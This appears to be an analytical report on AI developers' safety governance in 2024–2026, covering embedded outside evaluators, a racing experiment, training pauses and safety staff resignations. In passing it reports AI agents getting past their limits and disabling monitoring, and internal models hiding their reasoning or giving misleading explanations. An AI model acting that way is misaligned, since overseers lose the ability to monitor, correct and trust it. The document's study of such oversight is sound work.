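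A developer that kept a model in-house would give up sales but perhaps not its lead, because it could still use the model to write code and do research, and so build the successor faster. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a system in-house does not remove the risks. A model withheld from customers but used full time for AI research is therefore doubtful evidence of restraint.

### Letting outside evaluators in

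In September 2026 Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged that his company would do the same. The direct cost is small, since OpenAI's largest announced team has six people for four months. The companies risk more from what evaluators might publish. A damaging finding could put off customers or help someone sue, and a careless report could reveal trade secrets.

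Both companies first tried to limit that danger by seeking significant control over publication, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic then became more flexible, and on 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company computers, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams. They still cannot access customer data, legally privileged documents or the models' design. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto findings, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

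Most of Anthropic's other evaluators get less access. The company has three tiers of access, and evaluators in the lowest tier do narrow investigations and need its approval to publish. SecureBio, which is checking the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, is in that tier. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that an evaluator should not own shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially.

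A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer. Accenture, the consulting firm that Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, does not fit that standard well. The two companies already had a joint business group, and Anthropic pays for the evaluation, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The article also gives a rare budget figure, reporting that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Anthropic's share averages at least $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of its revenue at the third-quarter rate, and presumably covers only part of its safety work.

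OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November. In OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company named four assessors:

- Apollo Research will check for four months whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice. Its staff have "scoped rules of access", according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- Transluce will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception, as described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.
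- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. It also expects to test the company's monitoring.
- Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

This falls short of Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had fired, called Altman's pledge an "awkward overpromise"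 that the company was quietly abandoning. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

Apollo's terms offer some protection against a whitewash. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main ones. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material from a report, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concludes that it does not meet Altman's commitment.

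### An experiment on racing

Developers often cite their rivals to explain weaker safety promises, as Kaplan did. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) put people in a simplified version of that position in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They analysed the choices of 338 people recruited online, 44% of them from South Africa. Each played a company racing one other company to develop a technology.

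In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time, knowing the other's earlier choices. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Choosing Unsafe also earned more points that round, 2.4 rather than 1 against a Safe rival and 2 rather than 0.6 against an Unsafe one. After five rounds, the race had a 20% chance of ending after each further round, so it lasted nine rounds on average. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied shared them.

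The danger of choosing Unsafe was a setback that wiped out a winner's earnings. Its probability was

q = p × (Unsafe choices ÷ rounds played)

where p was a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players who lost the race faced no setback.

In a nine-round race with p at 60%, two players who always choose Safe each end with 59 points. If both always choose Unsafe, each can expect about 27. But a player who always chooses Safe against a rival who always chooses Unsafe gets only 5.4, so a player facing such a rival scores more by choosing Unsafe too. These figures come from applying the published rules and treating all points as equal.

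Fernández Domingos and Han registered two hypotheses in advance, and the results supported neither. Players chose Unsafe about equally often whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, and a separate test of their willingness to take risks did not predict their choices. The researchers added the 10% group later.

The results that gave the paper its title were exploratory, meaning the researchers had not committed in advance to testing for them. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. Among players who were level with their rival and had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were 1.8 to 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen Unsafe. For a player who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe, that raises the chance to about 65%.

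The evidence on falling behind is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step of lead lowered the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 26% in one full version of the analysis, which was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). In the other full version, the reduction was 21% and could easily be chance (p = 0.113). For a player who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimates instead link being ahead to slightly more Unsafe choices. These results therefore don't establish that falling behind drives unsafe development.

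The game's rules may also have produced part of the effect. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback, so a player who was sure to lose could choose Unsafe for the extra points at no risk. An AI developer in second place, however, can still cause a disaster and suffer the consequences.

A laboratory game like this can show that ordinary people copy a rival's risk-taking even when nobody tells them to, which makes the same behaviour in companies more believable, but it can't show how often companies do it. Because every player had a rival, the experiment also can't show that competition itself made people act less safely. Fernández Domingos and Han add that real races involve reputations and regulation, and that the harm in their game fell only on the player who took the risk.

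Copying can also spread caution, since players in the experiment were more likely to switch to Safe after a rival had chosen it. OpenAI's pledge to match Anthropic on embedded evaluators looks like an example. But making the same promise is easier than giving evaluators the same access, and the players could see exactly what their rivals had done.

### Which motives fit the evidence

Almost every motive for safety work grew stronger at once in the summer of 2026. The break-ins damaged reputations, alarmed staff, exposed weak security and made lawsuits more likely. The timing of a single pause is therefore weak evidence of which motive mattered most, and the details of each case are more useful.

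| Act of restraint | Explanations that fit best | What counts against other explanations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's training pauses | Security failures, liability, reputation | OpenAI has no founders with a majority of the votes |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Customer demand, reputation, liability | No law plainly required it |
| Anthropic's paused exercises and staff transfers | Security failures, customer demand | The formal federal demand for information came later |
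| Anthropic's delayed training run | Protection of trade secrets, EU security rules | It drew little publicity, so it did little for reputation |
| Anthropic's access for METR | Reputation, staff, founders' convictions | OpenAI faced similar laws but gave less access |
| OpenAI's outside assessors | Government pressure, reputation, liability | The access fell short of the public pledge |

Security failures are the simplest explanation for the pauses in training. Each pause began soon after models had got past the limits set on them, and the September pause ended once OpenAI had fixed the flaws it knew about. Even a company that did not care about its image would want to keep its agents out of its own servers. If this is the main reason, developers would still pause if doing so helped their reputations less, but the pauses would not lead to safety work on dangers that don't harm the developer's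 own systems.

The timing of OpenAI's announcements also fits the reputational explanation. The company disclosed the September pause within days but did not announce its end until 23 October, more than three weeks after training had resumed. A developer that wanted credit for caution would do this. There is also an innocent explanation for the delay. OpenAI announced a flaw in Brotli, a widely used compression tool, at the same time, and companies normally wait until a flaw is fixed before disclosing it, so that criminals can't exploit it.

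California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he wants a court to order changes and make the company give up profits from its risky practices. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Bonta's claim that the attack was one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit unfairly singled it out over a problem that every major developer has found.

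The pauses came before the lawsuit, so it cannot explain them, though OpenAI could have expected one from July onwards. Nor does it explain the outside assessors. OpenAI announced them on the day of the lawsuit, but Transluce had published its own agreement three days before. Fear of liability can also discourage openness. In the complaint, Bonta used OpenAI's own reports that its agents had been able to disable monitoring. Fear of lawsuits alone might have led the company to fix its systems and publish less.

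The federal inquiry is harder to rule out. The Federal Trade Commission sent Anthropic its formal demand in October, after the company had paused its exercises and moved its engineers. But Axios reported that the industry-wide investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Lawyers at either company might have known about the investigation and advised caution.

State and EU laws explain some security and disclosure work but not the most expensive steps. California requires developers to follow their published frameworks and report serious incidents. New York's similar law takes effect only in January 2027. EU rules go further, requiring developers of the most capable models to assess serious risks and protect the models against theft. Regulators were due to gain the power to fine these developers in August 2026. Part of Anthropic's delay to improve security may therefore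 have been compulsory. None of these laws plainly required OpenAI to shelve a model or stop training for 11 days.

Government pressure better explains OpenAI's use of outside assessors. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to outside audits but cannot be enforced in court. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* concludes that political pressure forced OpenAI to act. OpenAI said only that the assessments "also support" its commitments under the accord. But Mowshowitz thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the accord and clearly falls short of what Altman had promised the public 17 days earlier. That result would be enough for a company mainly trying to satisfy the government.

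Founders' voting control does not explain much by itself about whether developers keep safety promises. OpenAI paused training even though its founders lacked such control. Anthropic's founders were running the company both when it dropped its promise to pause and when it gave METR access. Founders who have control can still decide that a promise has become too burdensome to keep.

The effect of staff concern is just as hard to isolate. Employees at both companies had called for restraint, including in the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, and every pause gave them some of what they wanted, but the pauses also met the security teams' needs. The end of Superalignment is more informative, because in 2024 OpenAI faced no comparable security failure, accord or state lawsuit. The main pressure on it to provide the promised computing power came from its own researchers and the risk to its reputation,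 and it did not provide it.

The best comparison is between the two evaluator programmes. Both developers made nearly the same pledge within days, signed the same accord and faced much the same laws. OpenAI had the more damaging incident and the greater fear of a lawsuit, but Anthropic offered more, which suggests that neither liability nor the need to repair a reputation was decisive. Anthropic depends more on its image as the careful developer, and it probably has more staff who chose it for that reason and founders who believe in the work. The comparison cannot separate those three motives, and Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public, which gave it a temporary reason to look trustworthy.

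The share sale is no longer a reason for Anthropic to give METR access, now that the shares are trading. If Anthropic keeps that access in place after an embarrassing report, when investors would prefer silence and it could easily use OpenAI's weaker terms as an excuse, the share sale will look like a poor explanation. OpenAI will be tested sooner, when Transluce's six weeks and Apollo's four months of access end and it must decide whether to invite them back.

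## Whether resignations and staff letters changed what developers did

Staff can make a safety cut less profitable by leaving, objecting inside the company or speaking publicly. A worker who leaves gives up her unvested shares and perhaps a job she likes, and her employer has to replace her. At the $2 million per replacement assumed in the earlier example, a developer that saves $50 million a year by cutting safety work breaks even if 25 more people leave each year because of the cut. A handful of resignations will rarely outweigh the savings unless those people are unusually hard to replace or others follow them.

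Objecting inside the company usually harms both sides less than resigning does. The worker keeps her salary but may lose her managers' goodwill, and the employer loses some time or delays a release. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra to concerns that its researchers raised. This was hardly a protest, since finding such problems is part of their job and OpenAI also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. But objections that succeed quietly seldom become news, whereas people often resign after an objection has failed, so the public record probably makes staff look less influential than they are.

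Speaking publicly is riskier for both the worker and the employer. An employer may dismiss a worker who reveals something confidential, and other employers may then hesitate to hire her. The employer risks bad publicity, and regulators or opposing lawyers may quote its staff. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, said he gave up shares so that he could criticise the company later, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

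### The staff revolt of November 2023

The industry's most powerful staff protest so far got a chief executive reinstated. In November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman, reportedly because directors believed he had misled them. About 95% of the staff then signed a letter demanding that the board resign and bring him back, Transformer reports. They threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

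Here the order of events does support the claim that staff pressure changed the board's decision. The staff made a specific demand that the board had been resisting, and the board agreed to it within days. Microsoft and other investors also wanted Altman back, but their pressure worked largely because the staff seemed ready to leave. OpenAI could have replaced a few people, but losing some 700 at once would have left it with almost nobody to run its models.

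Staff also risked little by threatening to leave, because Microsoft had offered them all jobs. They may have signed out of loyalty to Altman, anger at a board that had barely explained itself, or worry about their money, since the company's collapse would have ruined a planned sale of employees' shares. The board had not publicly accused Altman of neglecting safety, so signing did not mean opposing caution. Still, the staff used their power to defeat the board, the only body that could overrule OpenAI's management. Staff with that much power could force out a director who defended a safety budget as easily as they could protect the budget.

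Jan Leike called on the board to resign but appears not to have signed the letter. Kokotajlo, the policy researcher Cullen O'Keefe, and Leopold Aschenbrenner of Leike's Superalignment team also appear not to have signed it. All four had left OpenAI within about six months.

### Jan Leike's move to Anthropic

Leike resigned in May 2024 after what he described as a long disagreement with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities. He said his team had been "struggling for compute" and urged OpenAI to put safety first. Transformer counts eight people known for their safety concerns who left between February and May. OpenAI reportedly dismissed two of them, Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for leaking information, though Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* says it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked.

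OpenAI did not do what Leike had asked, and it closed its Superalignment team the week he left. The resignations may even have hastened the team's end, since it might have struggled to continue after losing both its leaders.

Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that in July 2024 OpenAI reassigned the head of its Preparedness team, which tracked catastrophic risks. His successor stepped down less than a year later. OpenAI then divided the team's work among several groups and put safety governance under a committee whose leader changes every year. A spokesperson said the arrangement balanced experience with fresh perspectives. It may work well, but it did not create the better-resourced safety team that Leike had wanted.

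The likely costs help explain why OpenAI did not give way. Replacing eight people at $2 million each would cost $16 million, and a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 computing power was almost certainly worth much more. A company that looked only at replacement costs would therefore have let them leave.

One protest that spring did change a policy. Under OpenAI's exit agreements, departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. Kokotajlo refused to sign. After the press published the terms, OpenAI dropped them within days and released most former employees from them. The protest probably caused the change, which came soon after the publicity and dealt with exactly what Kokotajlo had objected to. But the concession did not reduce the computing power available for ChatGPT.

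Leike continued his research at Anthropic, so the industry lost little of his work. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who led its alignment work, also moved to Anthropic in August 2024, but left for another start-up the following February. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expresses the belief that researchers' choices of employer can change the companies they reject. He says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

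If a rival confirmed this, it would be strong evidence that the recruiting benefits of safety work cover its cost. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but worries that candidates may cite the practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic. Rivals would then overestimate how much it matters to recruits. That could still raise safety spending until a rival adopted the practice and found that candidates kept turning down its offers. OpenAI's conduct after Leike left doesn't fit Amodei's account very well. Few people have explained a move to Anthropic as publicly as Leike did, and the practice he wanted was a generous supply of chips for safety research.

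### Two resignations in February 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, left in February 2026. In his letter, quoted in Armageddon Prose's *Anthropic 'Head of the Safeguards Research Team' Resigns*, he warned of several connected crises, including AI and bioweapons, and wrote that staff "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". He did not ask for any particular change in the quoted passages, so it is hard to say what would have counted as success.

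Later that month Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. The company must have been working on the new policy before Sharma's letter appeared, so his resignation probably didn't cause the change, and it didn't prevent it. But Anthropic also began to hold back its Mythos model in February and did not release it until June. Amodei later said the delay probably lost the company a large part of its lead, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. These decisions could therefore be read as evidence that Anthropic responded to Sharma with either more caution or less.

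Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes an exchange in which Amodei and a critic, Nathan Calvin, drew up rival lists of this sort. Calvin's included the abandoned promise, and Amodei's included the Mythos delay. Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's examples were costly, but thinks that other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several of them. If so, staff pressure is only one of many possible explanations for even Anthropic's most expensive decisions.

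Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI the same month over advertising in ChatGPT, which she feared would give the company a reason to exploit what people confide to a chatbot. OpenAI said that advertisers would not influence ChatGPT's answers, and it had already begun testing advertisements when she explained her decision in the *New York Times*. One researcher's departure was unlikely to outweigh a new source of revenue that OpenAI badly wanted.

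### A letter that executives signed

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies signed a public letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to control the pace of automated AI research. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Mowshowitz stresses that they wanted governments and companies to prepare for a possible slowdown, not to begin one immediately. He thinks this helped attract signatures, because people could sign without agreeing on how dangerous AI was or whether it was time to act.

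Signing was also unusually safe. Metz and Ghaffary, in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*, list Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and of Meta's superintelligence laboratory among the signatories, so an Anthropic engineer who signed was agreeing with her boss. The request asked little of the companies, since it was addressed to the government and did not require any developer to stop anything on its own.

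The companies' replies were friendly or bland. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, and Anthropic welcomed the "broad agreement" (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). Meta declined to comment. Google told Metz and Ghaffary that it was committed to developing AI safely.

OpenAI paused some of its training in August. The attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI had disclosed only a week before the letter came out, is a simpler explanation for the pause than the letter is. Anthropic had said in June that the world should have the option to slow or pause AI work, so the letter endorsed a position that management at one leading developer already held. In September the US government set up a channel with China for reporting AI incidents, but this is much less than an agreed means of controlling the pace of research.

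The letter may have had more influence on the people who signed it. Schulman wrote beside his signature that it helped to establish "common knowledge" that developers might need to coordinate. An engineer who had worried privately could now see that more than a thousand colleagues and several executives shared her concern, which would make it easier to raise the subject at work. Amodei also used the letter's phrase for the titles of both his essays on slowing down, though he had signed the letter and so already agreed with it.

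### Jacob Coxon's warning

In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading developers of "gambling with our lives". His main concern was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him about the danger. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

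A few days later Amodei published his first essay on slowing down and committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that he had changed his mind over the previous few months. The first reason he gave was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer. Anthropic had also paused its riskier training exercises before Coxon left. Coxon's resignation may have affected when Amodei published, but there is no good evidence that it changed what Anthropic decided.

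The evidence that Coxon encouraged other staff to speak is better. AFP's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info* quotes posts from around that time by three safety researchers at OpenAI. Jasmine Wang responded to his resignation by warning about the dangers of rushing towards self-improving AI. Mikita Balesni gave the same 10% figure as Hubinger. Tomek Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so.

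### OpenAI's October dismissals

About three weeks later OpenAI dismissed all three. It said they had mishandled sensitive information and broken company rules, in work that partly involved an outside organisation that evaluates models. None of them had resigned on principle, so their case is weak evidence about whether such resignations work. It is better evidence that employees who talk to outsiders risk losing their jobs.

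The researchers gave a very different account, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's review of the Hugging Face attack. He said the company told him only that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, and put nothing in writing. He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' thinking. Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety groups. He took this as an accusation of leaking, which he denied.

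Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* prints in full a reply from OpenAI's research leaders, who said that the breach went beyond what the three had described and that they had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. They declined to give details because they generally keep employment matters private. Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right, because a company that wanted to silence critics would probably describe its decision in much the same words as one that had good reason to dismiss people for passing on secrets.

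How the dismissals affect other staff depends on which account they believe. The three researchers feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had already discouraged colleagues from speaking openly, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Researchers who expect to lose their jobs for talking to an evaluator will say less, even if OpenAI acted fairly.

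Staff kept talking. In November, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke to Axios about unreleased models (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). They spoke anonymously, whereas several staff had posted under their own names in September. The change is consistent with staff having become more afraid, but people who describe unreleased models to a reporter have always had reason to hide their names.

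The dismissed researchers had also asked OpenAI to keep its promise to admit outside monitors. OpenAI replied that it was already finalising the contracts. Korbak feared it would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR, but in November OpenAI named METR among its first four assessors. The letter may have made it more embarrassing for OpenAI to back out quietly, but OpenAI had made the promise weeks before the dismissals and was also under pressure from the White House accord.

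### Robinson's essay and the November warnings

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI after the dismissals and published his reasons in *The Atlantic*. He had spent three and a half years at the company, helped draft its Preparedness Framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. He objected to OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and then strengthening safeguards as problems appear, and wanted methods closer to those of nuclear power and aviation.

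Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'* reports that OpenAI replied that it was expanding its work with outside evaluators and improving its monitoring, and that it paused training or held back models when necessary. OpenAI had already done or promised all of this before he left, and none of it meant giving up the method he criticised. The clearest change was that OpenAI lost the person who had led the writing of the reports that outsiders use to judge its models.

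The people who spoke to Axios in November went further than Robinson. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* reports that some wanted an end to new training, and some said internal models had hidden their reasoning or given misleading explanations. OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

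Six days after the Axios report, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. Tech Trenches identifies this as the delay that Anthropic had already disclosed in its October prospectus, which would mean it was not a quick concession to the staff. Coxon had left early enough to influence the decision, but his best-known complaint was about self-improving AI, whereas Anthropic said it wanted the time mainly to improve the security of its model weights and the model's alignment.

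Amodei announced other changes at the same time. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional employees, about 2% of its workforce, to safety and security projects. Some of them were senior technical leaders. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Of the changes Anthropic made that autumn, this waiting period comes closest to answering Coxon's complaint. Tech Trenches objects that safety research is exempt and that Anthropic decides which research counts as safety.

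A new policy that closely matches a staff complaint is still weak evidence that the complaint caused it. Amodei had been calling for the same kind of restraint as his staff, so we cannot tell from the order of events who persuaded whom. A change that managers had openly resisted, as OpenAI's board resisted reinstating Altman, would be much better evidence of staff influence.

Investors did not seem to object to the delay. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning it became news, although index funds had to buy the stock that day. If shareholders expect a six-week delay to cost them little, staff do not need much power to obtain one. A six-month delay would be a harder test of staff influence.

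### Who is left to object

People who care most about safety are often the first to resign over it, and their departure can leave their colleagues less inclined to press for it. The economist Albert Hirschman argued more generally in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that when an organisation gets worse, the members who care most about quality leave early, and it loses its most determined critics.

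Suppose a safety department has 100 people, 20 of whom would openly oppose a dangerous release. If 15 of the 20 leave and only one in ten of their replacements would object, the department is left with six or seven objectors. It still has 100 people, so an outsider counting safety staff would not see the change.

The loss of one person can matter more than these averages suggest. For example, five researchers might be considering a letter of protest. The first will sign alone, the second will sign after one other person has, the third after two, and so on, so all five sign. If the second researcher has already resigned, only the first signs, because the third is waiting for two names.

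So many safety staff left OpenAI in 2024 that the departures were a real concern. According to Transformer, ten people, excluding administrative and communications staff, had contributed to a December 2023 announcement of grants for Superalignment research, and only three of them still worked at OpenAI by the following May. Senior staff also left in 2026. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* reports the exits of Chloé Bakalar, reportedly the company's only dedicated ethicist; Johannes Heidecke, who ran Safety Systems; and Josh Achiam, who had led the Mission Alignment team, which OpenAI disbanded earlier that year.

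The article does not claim that the three left for the same reason. It also gives the case for OpenAI's decision to place safety researchers among the people who build the models, where they may find problems earlier. But it may be harder for them to oppose a release when they work for the people who want it.

Staff who remain after a colleague leaves sometimes still speak up. Coxon's departure prompted others to do so, at least for a few weeks, and OpenAI still had outspoken safety researchers in September 2026, more than two years after Leike and his colleagues left. A resignation probably raises the pressure on a company while it is in the news, then lowers it unless the company hires people who are just as willing to object.

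Shaya Zarkesh, who left Anthropic around September, published an open letter to his former colleagues on 1 December. According to ITHome, a Chinese technology news site summarising a *Business Insider* story, he left partly because he was no longer sure that Anthropic's existence made the world better. He praised its research, its efforts to recruit altruistic people and its sacrifices for safety. But he thought its distrust of competitors, especially OpenAI, had alienated the people it hoped to influence, and he urged Amodei and Altman to talk to each other more.

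It is too soon to compare Anthropic's conduct before and after Zarkesh's letter. The letter is mainly useful as an account of the company's culture, which he had once called a "hive mind". He argued that Anthropic keeps pushing AI forward largely because it does not trust anyone else to lead, and that this gives it a reason to think badly of its rivals. If employees who doubt that reasoning tend to leave, the remaining staff will increasingly be people who might accept less testing to keep Anthropic ahead.
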